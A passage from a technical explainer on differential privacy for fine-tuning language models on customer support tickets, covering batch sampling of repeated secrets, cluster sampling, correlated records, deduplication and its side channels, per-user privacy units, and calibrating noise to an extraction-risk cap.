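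The same split would work for weights over private sources such as notes and tickets, because the argument does not depend on what the weights control. But if a customer has a ticket in each part, or a code occurs in both, the privacy losses of the two stages add up for that customer or code.

### Pieces that enter a batch together

Engineers who train a chat model often split each conversation into one training row per reply and repeat the earlier messages in each row as context. If the customer gives the code in the first message, a conversation with five replies produces five rows that contain it. These copies are drawn independently if the loader samples each row separately, but a loader that samples whole conversations puts all five rows in the same batch.

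Because k rows in one batch can shift the sum by kC, the accountant has to treat them as one record with a clipping norm k times as large, or equivalently one record with a noise multiplier of σ/k. With two rows, in units of C, the observer of one step compares N(0, σ²) with one of these:

- rows drawn independently: N(J, σ²), where J is 0, 1 or 2 and follows Binomial(2, q)
- rows drawn together: (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(2, σ²)

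The order-2 Rényi divergence of a step is about 4q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1) when two records are drawn independently and q²(e^(4/σ²) − 1) when they are always drawn together. At σ = 1 these are 6.9q² and 53.6q². The joint value is larger because drawing both records together doubles the shift from C to 2C, and the size of the shift enters the exponent. Drawing them independently only makes a shift of C about twice as likely.

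| Rows with the code | Cap, drawn independently | Cap, drawn together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 2 | 45 in a million | about 0.5% |
| 5 | about 0.5% | at least 79% |

For two rows drawn together, the Gaussian formula gives μ = 2.3 and a cap of 0.74%. The formula overstates the cap here, as it did for ten separate copies, so the table uses an estimate from the exact distribution of the loss. The 79% figure comes from a test in which the observer looks for any batch whose sum exceeds six standard deviations, which happens by chance in about one run in a million. A batch that contains all five rows passes this threshold 16% of the time, and the conversation enters about ten batches, so no valid cap can be lower than 79%.

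The gap nearly closes when the noise is large. At σ = 5, the order-2 privacy loss for two joint rows is only about 6% higher than for two independent rows. The fine-tuning runs at risk are those with σ near or below 1.

A code that occurs in a single row can also lose protection if nine other rows from the same conversation are always in the same batch. Those nine rows can shift the sum by up to 9C, which lets an observer identify the batches that contain the conversation. The observer then only has to determine whether the tenth row was there, and amplification no longer helps to hide it. The cap is then 5.6%, the same as for an observer who has read the batch log.

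If each row is sampled with its own coin flip, the two-row cap returns to 45 in a million. The company can also sum the gradients of all the rows in a conversation and clip the total to C. The conversation then becomes the privacy unit, and the cap returns to seven in a million no matter how many of the conversation's rows contain the code.

Packing, which fills fixed-length sequences with whatever text comes next, complicates the choice of privacy unit. Sinha and colleagues pack several short documents into one sequence and split long documents across several. A sequence-level guarantee fully covers a short document but covers a long one only through the group-privacy conversion. If the program fills sequences in order, removing one ticket also shifts all the later text and changes thousands of sequences, even those holding unrelated documents. A guarantee for one sequence does not cover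 that change. Replacing the removed ticket with blank tokens of the same length keeps the other sequences unchanged.

The same caution applies to any processing of the data before training. *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data* (Drechsler and Bailie, 2026) gives the example of statistical agencies that fill gaps in a survey by copying answers from another respondent. The copied person then contributes to several records, so a guarantee for one record protects that person less than the stated ε suggests. A company creates the same problem when it uses a language model to paraphrase its tickets for more training data.

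### Clusters and lost amplification

Survey statisticians have a name for drawing whole groups at once. In cluster sampling, an agency divides the population into groups such as towns, picks some groups at random and interviews everyone in them. Bun and colleagues prove matching upper and lower limits on amplification for clusters of equal size. If the agency picks a fraction p of the clusters, each with n people, and then runs an ε-private analysis, the worst-case guarantee is

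ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)·p/(p + (1 − p)·e^(−2nε))).

When 2nε is large, the exponential vanishes, the fraction becomes 1, and ε′ equals ε. The table uses p = 0.01.

| People per cluster | ε′ when ε = 1 | ε′ when ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling of individuals | 0.017 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.0028 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.0996 |

At ε = 1, clusters of five people are enough to remove practically all the benefit of a 1% sample. The value in the row for one person per cluster is worse than the value for plain sampling because the two results define neighbouring datasets differently.

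The working paper illustrates the cause with an analyst who picks one of two clusters at random and publishes its size with Laplace noise. One cluster is empty and the other has b people. When b is large, the published number reveals which cluster the analyst picked, so adding one person to the empty cluster changes the output probabilities by almost the full factor e^ε. The problem remains even when the clusters have similar members. If both contain n people with random yes-or-no answers, their totals differ by an amount that grows with √n, and for large n the noise no longer covers the difference.

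These theorems describe the worst case over all ε-DP analyses, so their numbers do not carry over directly to DP-SGD, but the effect behind them does. Suppose a company stores its 100,000 tickets in ten files, one per product, and each batch uses 10% of the tickets from one randomly chosen file. Every ticket still has a 1% chance of being used at each step. But tickets about one product probably push the model in a recognisable direction, and an observer who can tell which file was in use can narrow a ticket's possible appearances to the 100 steps that used its file, where its sampling rate is 0.1. The Gaussian formula then gives μ = 1.31 and a cap of about 0.03%, roughly 40 times the original. Only the random choice within the file still helps, which agrees with Drechsler and Bailie's conclusion that amplification in multistage surveys generally comes from the stages that select individuals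 or households.

Taking every hundredth ticket from a sorted list, starting at a random place, has the same weakness, because an attacker who knows the order can treat the list as 100 fixed clusters. Bun and colleagues find that this systematic sampling amplifies privacy as well as simple random sampling does only if the order is random and secret.

### Does differential privacy assume independent records?

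Even when records are sampled independently, they can contain information about one another, which is a harder problem than how they enter batches. Researchers have argued since 2011 about what differential privacy guarantees in that case. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019) traces the argument and proposes a way to settle it.

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala began the critical side of the debate by asking whether a privacy definition can hide the evidence that someone took part in the process that produced the data. They argued that one record holds all that evidence only if records are independent, and in 2012 they wrote that differential privacy assumes independence. In their social-network example, Bob joins a network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends. Deleting Bob's account and his own links does not remove the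 friendship between Alice and Charlie, which is evidence that Bob took part.

Defenders of the original view replied that the definition contains no such assumption. The inequality compares two datasets that differ in one record, whatever process produced them. Cynthia Dwork, who introduced the term in a 2006 paper, had already written there that a harmful disclosure could still occur, and that the guarantee was only that a person's own data would not be its cause. Frank McSherry, another of the founders, later distinguished between secrets *from* a person, which the person hands over, and secrets *about* a person, which others may work out without their help. He questioned whether preventing the second kind of inference is privacy, since it would also prevent much of science.

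Tschantz and colleagues show that the two sides read the phrase "changing one record" differently. Their example is a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who both answer a survey about a genetic disease. Let D₁ be Ada's answer and O the published result. One reading compares the probability of O among worlds where Ada's answer is yes with its probability among worlds where it is no:

P[O = o | D₁ = yes] ≤ e^ε · P[O = o | D₁ = no].

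Differential privacy guarantees this inequality in general only if the answers are independent. When Ada has the disease, Byron is also more likely to have it, and both answers influence O. If their answers always agreed, the true factor could reach e^(2ε) instead of e^ε, which at ε = 2.1 is 67 instead of 8.2.

The other reading imagines someone reaching into the database and changing Ada's answer, while Byron's stays as it was. In the notation of causal inference, this is

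P[O = o | do(D₁ = yes)] ≤ e^ε · P[O = o | do(D₁ = no)].

This inequality holds for every joint distribution of the data if and only if the mechanism is differentially private. It limits the effect of Ada's answer but not the effect of her disease, which affects the result through both her answer and her son's.

The causal reading seems to describe correctly what the definition guarantees, and it matches the extraction proof, which compares training with the ticket to training without it. But the critics are right that this guarantee differs from what people expect from the word "private", and Tschantz and colleagues accept this. They point out that someone who thinks a study is too dangerous gains little by staying out, because the others' data would reveal nearly the same things, so that person would have to persuade the others to stay out too.

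Attempts to repair the definition have had problems of their own. One idea is to require that someone without the record could have simulated the output from the rest of the data. But if the records are strongly correlated, the simulator can reconstruct the missing one from the others. The thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* gives an example in which a program that publishes its data unchanged would count as private under one such definition.

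### Membership tests when the training data come from one place

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, measured how much dependence in the data can help an attacker. The usual experiment splits one dataset at random into members, which train the model, and non-members. They instead drew members and non-members from different groups, such as patients of different hospitals. They scored each attack by its advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For a random split, they prove that the advantage is at most about 0.46 at ε = 1, essentially the same limit as for telling two neighbouring datasets apart.

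That limit fails when the data are dependent. If all n training records are identical, only group privacy applies, with a factor of e^(nε). The experiments ran standard attacks, which used no information about the groups, on small neural networks trained with DP. When a clustering program divided US census records into two dissimilar halves, the attacks came close to a perfect advantage for ε of 1 and above. A model trained only on women's records at ε = 0.01 leaked about as much, by this measure, as one trained without privacy protection on equal numbers of men's and women's records.

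Naturally occurring groups gave smaller effects. Attacks did clearly better when the members came from one of four hospitals with heart patients, or from one of two Portuguese schools, than after the researchers shuffled the groups together. The increase was modest for Texas hospital stays with members from a single health region. Differences between two versions of the same 1994 census, prepared by different research groups, helped the attacks considerably.

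These results do not show that DP-SGD leaked individual records. The main attacks label a record as a member when the model has a low loss on it, and a model trained on one group tends to have a low loss on everyone in that group. The gender experiment supports this explanation. When Humphries and colleagues tested fresh records with the same mix of men and women as the training data, the model was about as accurate on them as on the training records, so an attack based on loss would probably have called many of those people members too. When men dominated the training data, the attack's advantage became negative because the women's incomes were easier to predict.

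In these experiments, an attacker who discovers that a model fits a patient's data unusually well may still correctly infer which hospital treated the patient. But withholding the record would not have prevented that inference, and the inference does not help the attacker recover a random code. If the company plants clinical notes as canaries and holds back support tickets, its audit measures how different the two kinds of text are. The company can avoid this by randomly choosing which canaries to plant within each source, and it can check that this worked with a blind classifier like Maricato's.

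### Charging correlated text to the baseline

As with near-duplicates, the extraction cap covers related records if the company either counts them as copies or includes them in the baseline guess rate κ. If it does neither, the cap is invalid.

Take a secret that is easier to guess than a code, such as which of 100 branch offices handles a customer's account. With no other information κ is 1%, and the Gaussian approximation for the example run gives a cap of 2.8%. Now suppose a relative has also written to the company, and relatives use the same branch half the time. The cap then depends on how the company treats the relative's ticket:

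| Treatment of the relative's ticket | κ | Copies | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (invalid) | 1% | 1 | 2.8% |
| Counted as a second copy | 1% | 2 | 6.9% |
| Added to the attacker's knowledge | 50% | 1 | 66% |

The second row is valid only for an attacker who has read neither ticket. The last row is for an attacker who may have read the relative's ticket. That attacker could already achieve 50%, which is most of the row's 66%.

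Counting copies works only when there are few related records. Suppose a model learns from thousands of clinical notes that patients who take a certain drug nearly always have a certain condition. No useful group guarantee covers thousands of records, so κ has to include this knowledge. If an employer knows that a patient takes the drug and the pattern holds 95% of the time, κ is 95% and the cap is at least that high. The model would have revealed the same pattern without that patient's note.

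The choice matters less for a randomly generated code. Other customers' text doesn't help predict the code, however similar the customers are, unless someone derived that text from the code, as in a quoted reply or an agent's summary.

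## Can deduplication and limits per person restore the cap?

If five tickets contain the recovery code, the cap in the example run rises from seven in a million to about 0.5%. Deleting the extra copies greatly reduces leakage in practice, but deduplication misses many copies, and its more ambitious forms can invalidate the ε that the company reports. Limiting what each person contributes gives a valid guarantee that covers a customer's own repetitions, but it requires more noise. Neither remedy gives much protection to a secret that many people mention.

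### How much deduplication reduces leakage

Much of the advice to deduplicate for privacy goes back to *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022). The researchers had models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate text without a prompt, then counted how often each 100-character passage of the training data appeared. The models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy, whereas a model that simply replayed its training data would generate it ten times as often. This faster-than-proportional rise held across model sizes, passage lengths and sampling methods. Doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled how often the models generated passages at every copy count.

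Kandpal and colleagues then compared two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4, a large collection of web text, and the other on a version of C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the first model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data and the second produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. An attack that compares the model with a reference model could still easily separate the second model's leaked passages from new text, with an AUC of 0.87, against 0.88 for the first model. Kandpal and colleagues also argued that deduplication is still needed with differential privacy.

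*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that exact deduplication of C4 cut the share of memorized sequences from 3.6% to 1.2% among those with fewer than 35 repeats, but did not help for sequences with more than about 100 repeats in the original data. According to the paper, this is because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text misses some copies, and when a text has hundreds of copies, many of them probably remain.

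A program that removes repeated passages of 50 tokens or more can miss a repeated recovery code. A six-digit code takes up only a few tokens, so two tickets can contain the same one without sharing a passage that long.

### Copies that a search misses

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much near-copies matter in fine-tuning. They planted 100-token sequences in a set of public-domain books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. A membership attack reached an AUC of 0.59 with a single copy of a sequence and 0.90 with ten exact copies. With ten near-copies, it still reached 0.87 when four tokens were changed in each copy and 0.68 when about a third were changed. Four evenly spaced changes are enough to hide the copies from a search for 50-token repeats. Such near-copies are common in the Pile, where almost 30% of the repeated sequences also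 had at least one near-copy that differed by no more than four tokens.

A looser search removes more near-duplicates, but not all of them. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) deduplicated a set of news articles, removing pairs that shared at least 80% of their five-token runs, and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the result. They tested the model on articles that were not in the training data but had a relative that was. A membership test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% flagged 92% of these articles as training data when the relative had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, and 99% when the similarity was 0.7 to 0.8. In a separate run, it flagged only 10% of articles when the relative was a paraphrase with few words in common.

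That last figure can understate the risk from paraphrases, because it measures how familiar a particular wording is to the model, while an attacker wants the fact in any wording. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining models from scratch on data that included made-up biographies, each inserted up to 256 times. In one version every copy of a biography was a different paraphrase, and attackers could still recover personal details from the model. When the attacker knew only the person's name, the larger model was more accurate after many paraphrases than after many exact copies. This result is more relevant to the recovery code, because customers who reword a complaint still type the same six digits.

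Wei and colleagues also recommend diluting sensitive text with more data and placing it early in training. In their tests, the same inserted texts left a weaker mark in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Dilution also helps under the accounting for DP-SGD. If the company had 500,000 tickets instead of 100,000 and kept to 1,000 batches of about 1,000, q would fall to 0.002, and the cap for five copies would return to about seven in a million. Few companies have that much more data to add. Early placement helped because models forgot text they saw only in the first quarter of training. But it conflicts with drawing every batch at random from the whole collection, and the usual guarantee already covers an observer who saw the early updates, so later forgetting doesn't strengthen it.

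### Why removing near-copies can break the guarantee

The accountant's ε covers training sets that differ by one record, but a customer needs a guarantee for the archive before deduplication. The same ε applies to the archive only if adding one ticket to it changes at most one record in the training set.

Exact matching of whole tickets passes this test because, if the program keeps one copy of each distinct text, adding a ticket either adds one record or changes nothing. The ε therefore remains valid, and five identical tickets count as one.

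With approximate matching, adding one ticket can change many records, because that ticket may resemble many others that do not resemble each other. If there are fifty such tickets, the program keeps all fifty when the added ticket is absent. When it is present, the program may treat the whole cluster as duplicates and keep only the added ticket, which changes 51 records. Removing repeated passages has a similar effect. If an agent's summary quotes fifty customers, adding it can alter fifty tickets.

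*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) describes an attack that exploits the dependence between records that deduplication creates. An attacker who can add records to the archive plants several that resemble the target record but not each other. Deduplication removes the planted records if the target is present and keeps them if it is absent. The attacker then tests the finished model for the planted records, which can be much easier to detect than the target itself.

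They first tested the attack on image classifiers trained without differential privacy. With eight planted images per target, it found 90.4% of the targets that were present, at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, compared with 2.9% for a standard membership attack. They also describe a version for text, in which the attacker knows all of a form except one word, such as a diagnosis, and works out that word by seeing which planted strings survived.

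The second experiment combined deduplication with DP-SGD and planted 256 near-copies of one image. When the accountant gave an ε of 1, 1.5 or 3, the measured ε was at least 7.5, 17 or 22, respectively. For a six-digit code and δ = 0.00001, a guarantee of ε = 3 would cap the chance that a single guess is right at about 30 in a million, while ε = 22 would set no limit. The DP-SGD accounting was correct for the data left after deduplication, but it did not cover the deduplication itself.

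A support archive is exposed to this attack because anyone who can open a ticket can plant text. Form letters and quoted replies could produce the same kind of cluster even without an attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues still advise practitioners to deduplicate, because the known danger of repeated data is greater than that of the side channel. That is sound advice for models without a formal guarantee, but a company that publishes an ε has to be more selective. It can keep ε valid by removing duplicates only when whole tickets match exactly, but approximate matching gives no such assurance.

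### Bounding the cost of preprocessing

Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, offer a way to keep approximate deduplication and calculate how much it weakens the privacy guarantee. They describe the preprocessing with two numbers, the most other records that one record can change and the greatest distance it can move any of them. Deleting a record counts as a distance of 1.

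They also introduce smooth Rényi differential privacy. Ordinary group privacy counts changed records, so fifty slightly edited records cost as much as fifty replaced ones. The smooth version instead bounds the Rényi divergence between two runs by the total distance between their datasets, even if every record differs a little. The proof combines the two kinds of guarantee:

1. Take two archives that differ in one record, and preprocess each.
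2. Build an intermediate dataset from the shared records, preprocessed as in the second archive, plus the first archive's own extra record.
3. The intermediate dataset differs from the second training set in one record, so the ordinary guarantee covers that difference.
4. It may differ from the first training set in many records, but the total distance is at most the product of the two numbers, so the smooth guarantee covers that difference.
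5. A version of the triangle inequality for Rényi divergence joins the two bounds.

The gain depends on how gently the preprocessing treats each record. Take a single release with Gaussian noise, whose Rényi cost at order α is αε²/2. If one record can change p others and move each by at most η, the total cost for orders of 11 and above is at most

1.05·α·ε²·(1 + η²p²).

If the program replaces near-copies with their average, with p = 10 and η = 0.1, the bound on privacy loss is 2.1αε², about four times the original. If it deletes them, η is 1 and the bound is about 106αε². Treating the eleven changed records as a group gives 60.5αε², so for deletion the new bound does not improve on group privacy. Averaging makes the method attractive for numerical data, but it has no obvious counterpart for support tickets.

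Hu and colleagues' work leaves two more gaps for the company. They give explicit bounds for deduplication followed by full-batch training, but none for deduplication followed by DP-SGD with randomly sampled batches. The bound also depends on the largest cluster that could occur, and in the worst case one extra record can cause the deletion of the entire dataset. To handle this, they propose a noisy test before training. The program measures how many records would have to change before the dataset became such a case, adds Laplace noise, and does not train if the result is too small. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 for the test, the threshold is about 14.5 records. They work this out in full for a method that compresses numerical data, and say that the same approach works for other preprocessing.

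The company can still use group privacy without a special theorem. If it can show that one ticket never affects more than four others, the cap for the five changed records is about 0.5%, the same as the original cap.

### Making the person the privacy unit

User-level differential privacy groups texts by author instead of searching for similar ones. Two neighbouring datasets differ by everything that came from one person, so ε covers all of a customer's tickets, including reworded ones that a search would miss. Deduplicating within one customer's tickets also becomes safe, because the outcome depends on no one else's data.

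Fine-tuning often uses a smaller privacy unit. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses one document per unit, to reflect settings in which each document corresponds to a different individual. In a support archive, several documents can correspond to the same individual.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang et al., 2024) compares two ways to protect all of a person's records together. The first, group privacy, keeps at most k records from each person, samples records as usual, and raises σ until the guarantee for a group of k records meets the target ε. The second, called user-wise DP-SGD, draws a random batch of people instead of records, averages the gradients from some of each person's records, and clips each person's average to length C. The rest of the step is the same as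 in ordinary DP-SGD.

Clipping per person is essential here. Drawing all of a customer's tickets together but clipping each one separately would be cluster sampling, which loses most of the amplification.

In the example run, the two methods require similar increases in noise. Suppose the 100,000 tickets come from 20,000 customers with five tickets each. Group privacy with k = 5 can keep every ticket, but σ has to rise from 1 to about 3.9 to bring the five-ticket cap back to seven in a million. Sampling customers with q = 0.01 and σ = 1 gives the same cap, but an average batch then holds 200 customers instead of 1,000 tickets, so the noise is five times as large relative to the sum. Drawing 1,000 customers per batch means q = 0.05, which again requires a σ of about 3.9.

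The differences in the experiments were also small. Chua, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) on Enron e-mails, with the sender as the unit, and on book summaries, with the book as the unit. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) after tuning each method.

| Data and privacy level | Group privacy | Per-person DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Enron, ε = 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
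| Enron, ε = 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| Enron, ε = 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| Enron, ε = 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |
| Book summaries, ε = 0.5 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| Book summaries, ε = 1 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| Book summaries, ε = 3 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| Book summaries, ε = 8 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

Per-person DP-SGD was better than the group method in seven of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.2 in perplexity. Adding privacy made a far larger difference. With ten records per sender and no noise, perplexity on the Enron e-mails was 19.5 for the group method and 18.6 for the per-person method, compared with about 28 at ε = 8. The implementation may partly explain the ranking, since the group method repeated records for people who had fewer than k. The paper acknowledges this and notes that group privacy is easier to build on top of existing software. A concurrent study by Charles and colleagues, on larger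 collections of news and programming questions, also found per-person DP-SGD usually better.

The limit k matters more when contributions are uneven. The median Enron sender wrote two of the training messages, and the most prolific wrote 5,049. A higher limit keeps more of the prolific writers' text but requires more noise for everyone. With randomly chosen records and group privacy, k = 5 was best at ε = 1 and k = 10 at ε = 8. Per-person DP-SGD avoids this tradeoff because averaging more records per person does not change the noise. On the book summaries, it generally improved with larger k.

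A more elaborate method from the theoretical literature adds less noise when people's gradients are close together. Chua, Huang and colleagues found that it would help only if the distance between gradients were at most about a tenth of the clipping norm, but in their data the distance was about equal to the clipping norm.

### Records that belong to several people

All of this assumes that each record has one owner. If Alice writes to Bob about his surgery, a guarantee for senders protects Alice's text but gives Bob no specific protection. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, attribute each record to everyone involved, such as the sender and all recipients of an e-mail. They then choose a subset in which no person has more than k records, and train on it with group privacy.

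Choosing that subset is hard when records have several owners. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that with one owner per record, each person's records can be picked separately. With several owners, keeping a record uses up part of each owner's allowance, and finding the largest possible subset is NP-hard. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues use a greedy method. They sort the records by number of owners, fewest first, then go through the list once and keep each record unless one of its owners has already reached the limit.

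They tested this on the abstracts of about 1.7 million scientific papers, with the authors as owners. At a limit of two, the greedy method kept 370,019 abstracts, which was nearly optimal, since an exact solver found only 374,663. At a limit of three, the greedy method kept 475,831. Both limits discarded most of the data.

The greedy method also favours papers with few authors, although papers with more authors were at least as useful for training. Compared with a random subset of the same size, the greedy subset raised the test loss about as much as dividing ε by at least √2 would. Repeating records of people who were still below the limit helped on this dataset, because a larger training set reduces the relative noise. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes a distributed version for very large collections, which can also set a different limit for each person.

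The company has to be selective about whom it counts as an owner of each record. Suppose 50 agents answer all 100,000 tickets, and the company counts each agent as an owner of the tickets they answer. A limit of five records per person would then leave at most 250 tickets. To keep more, the company would have to leave its staff unprotected or give them a much higher limit.

Limiting contributions raises the same problem as deduplication, because whether the program keeps one customer's record depends on which other people's records exist. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues avoid this by using a weaker guarantee. It compares two datasets that have the same list of who took part in which record and differ only in the text of one person's records. It hides what Bob wrote and what others wrote to him, but not the fact that they corresponded. That is enough for the extraction cap, because blanking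 out every record that involves Bob removes his code from the data and leaves the attacker with a blind guess. A guarantee that also hid Bob's presence would be stronger, but Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues know of no method for it that scales to training a language model.

The remedies differ most when a code occurs in several forms. Suppose a customer sent the code in two identical tickets and two reworded ones, and a technician copied it into a note. The table keeps σ = 1, q = 0.01 and 1,000 steps for each unit.

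| Remedy | Units that contain the code | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | about 0.5% |
| Exact deduplication of whole tickets | 4 | about 0.12% |
| Per-person clipping, with the technician as a separate person | 2 | 45 in a million |
| At most one record per customer, with the note attributed to the customer | 1 | 7 in a million |

The last two rows have fewer units in an average batch, so the same σ harms the model more. The last row also holds only if the company knows that the note concerns this customer. If the technician wrote it without a customer number, the program would count it as someone else's record, and the cap would be at least 45 in a million.

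### Secrets that many people mention

Limits per person do not help when different people reveal the same thing. If ten tenants of an office building each mention its door code once, all ten are within any limit, and in the example run the cap on that code is roughly a quarter. Deduplication will not help either if each tenant words the mention differently.

A larger privacy unit would cover them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* notes that the same methods work for whole organisations, so the company could treat each client firm as one unit. But if its 20,000 customers worked for 500 firms, a sampling rate of 0.01 would put five firms in an average batch. Their clipped gradients would add up to at most 5C, while the noise would have a standard deviation of C in every coordinate. The model would probably learn very little, and the guarantee would still not cover the door code if a courier from another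 firm had mentioned it.

If secrets have a recognisable format, such as six-digit codes, the company can replace every six-digit number with a placeholder before training. This rule handles each ticket separately, so ε remains valid. A search for near-copies does not keep ε valid, because one ticket can change how others are treated. The rule also removes every copy it matches, whoever wrote it. It will miss a code spelled out in words, and no such rule will find a diagnosis that several relatives describe in different ways.

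## How should the noise be set and the guarantee reported?

Most teams pick an ε by convention, often between 2 and 10, and work out afterwards what it protects. With the extraction cap, the company can instead start from the highest leak probability it will accept and solve for the noise multiplier σ. In the example run, a random six-digit code that appears in at most two tickets needs a σ of just under 1 to keep the cap below 1 in 10,000. Protecting a yes-or-no fact about a customer takes nearly twice as much noise.

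### From an acceptable risk to a noise multiplier

The calculation has five steps:

1. **Choose the privacy unit.** It can be a ticket, a conversation or a customer. Every later number refers to this unit.
2. **Estimate the baseline guess rate κ** for both the least guessable and the most guessable secrets that matter. Random codes are at one end, and facts such as a diagnosis or a branch office are at the other.
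3. **Bound the copy count k,** the number of units that may contain the same secret, including quoted replies and agents' summaries.
4. **Set a target** for the chance of extraction. It has to be above κ, because a blind guess already succeeds that often. No amount of noise can hold a four-digit code below 1 in 10,000.
5. **Solve for σ,** with the sampling rate q and the number of steps T already fixed, and take the largest σ that any of the secrets requires.

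The second step leaves the most room for judgement. Kulynych and colleagues, whose 2025 paper proved the 1 − f(κ) cap for several kinds of attack, give the example of guessing a patient's HIV status. A marketer who targets nobody in particular can guess only from the population's prevalence, while a journalist can look up the patient's demographics and guess better. They warn that a company could make its risk look small by choosing an unrealistically low baseline. For high-risk releases, such as a public model, they recommend limiting the largest gain an attacker could make at any baseline.

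The target should also reflect the number of secrets. If 50,000 customers each sent their own code twice, a cap of 1 in 10,000 would still allow an attacker with one guess per customer to recover up to five codes on average.

### The example run, worked through

Suppose the unit is one ticket and the secret is a random six-digit code with 19.9 bits of entropy, so κ is one in a million. At most two tickets contain it, the attacker has one guess, and the target is 1 in 10,000. The run still uses q = 0.01 and 1,000 steps.

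In the Gaussian approximation, the cap is Φ(−4.75 + μ). Φ(−3.72) is 1 in 10,000, so the cap stays at or below that level if μ is at most 4.75 − 3.72 = 1.03. The two-copy formula gives μ = 1.03 at σ ≈ 0.88.

That σ is probably slightly too low, because the approximation understates the far tail. The generic group conversion, which overstates the risk, gives an upper bound of 76 in a million at σ = 1, so σ = 1 certainly meets the target. The smallest sufficient σ probably lies between 0.88 and 1. Google's accounting library, which handles repeated records jointly, could compute it precisely.

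Small changes in the assumptions matter more than that uncertainty. The table gives the σ that the Gaussian formula requires for the same q and T.

| Requirement | σ |
|---|---|
| Code in two tickets, one guess, cap of 1 in 10,000 | 0.88 |
| Same, but five guesses before the login page locks | 1.13 |
| Same as the first row, but a cap of 1 in 100,000 | 1.47 |
| Same as the first row, but the code is in five tickets | 1.69 |
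| Any secret in two tickets, attacker gains at most 15 percentage points | 1.81 |

The last row covers guessable facts, and it determines σ if the company cares about protecting them. If the company cares only about codes, finding three overlooked copies helps more than any refinement of the accounting.

The company can offset some of the extra noise with larger batches. Doubling the average batch to 2,000 tickets raises the σ in the first row from 0.88 to 1.40, but the noise per ticket falls by about 20% because the sum contains twice as many gradients. In the last row, the same change lowers the noise per ticket by only about 5%, and in both cases it doubles the computation. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the same diminishing returns. They also advise fixing the number of passes over the data before computing σ, because each additional step uses up privacy. The computed guarantee still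 holds if the run stops early, but not if it is extended.

### Calibrating to attack risk instead of epsilon

The usual practice sets σ to reach a chosen ε at a fixed δ, then converts that one pair into a bound on attacks. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, show that the detour through ε adds unnecessary noise. Their program works directly with the distribution of the privacy loss. For a trial value of σ, it does the following:

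1. Compute the distribution of the total loss with the record absent, and again with it present.
2. Find the threshold that the loss exceeds with probability α when the record is absent, where α is the false-positive rate of interest.
3. Read off how often the loss exceeds that threshold when the record is present. This is the highest true-positive rate any test can reach.
4. Raise σ if the rate is above the target, lower it if not, and repeat.

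For extraction, α is the baseline guess rate and the rate in step 3 is the cap. One evaluation takes about half a second, and a full search for a 10,000-step run takes about a minute.

Direct calibration needed as little as half the noise of the usual practice for the same limit on membership attacks. It also raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to label film-review sentences as positive or negative by 18.3 percentage points at the same guaranteed risk. The 2025 paper compared its method with a Rényi-based bound on reconstruction. The required noise fell by about 20%, and accuracy on the same task rose from 52% to 70% when the attacker's gain was limited to 15 points. The task has two possible answers, so 52% is barely better than chance. The improvement is therefore largest where strict limits had made the model nearly useless, and a company with a lot of data and a loose limit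 should expect a smaller one.

Direct calibration also saves little noise for a rare code. With δ = 0.000001, a single (ε, δ) pair meets the two-copy target whenever ε is at most about 2.25, which corresponds to a σ only slightly below 1. Using the pair adds unnecessary noise mainly when κ is far above δ. For the one-in-ten guess, for example, ε = 2.1 gave a cap of 82% instead of 19%.

Choosing ε by convention can add too much noise or too little. An ε of 1 at that δ would require a σ of roughly 1.5, more than the code needs. Under the generic conversion, an ε of 8 would put no limit on the extraction of a code with two copies. Excess noise can reduce accuracy, and some models in the experiments by Noor and colleagues lost most of theirs at ε = 5.

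The 2024 paper also reports that calibrating σ only to the attacker's greatest advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, cut the noise by a factor of up to 3.5 but can let attacks do better at low false-positive rates. With the advantage limited to 0.5, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10% could be about 30 percentage points higher than under standard calibration, though the increase is smaller for Gaussian noise. The risk to rare codes depends on how well attacks do at low false-positive rates, so the last row of the table should be required in addition to the first.

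### What a high epsilon leaves exposed

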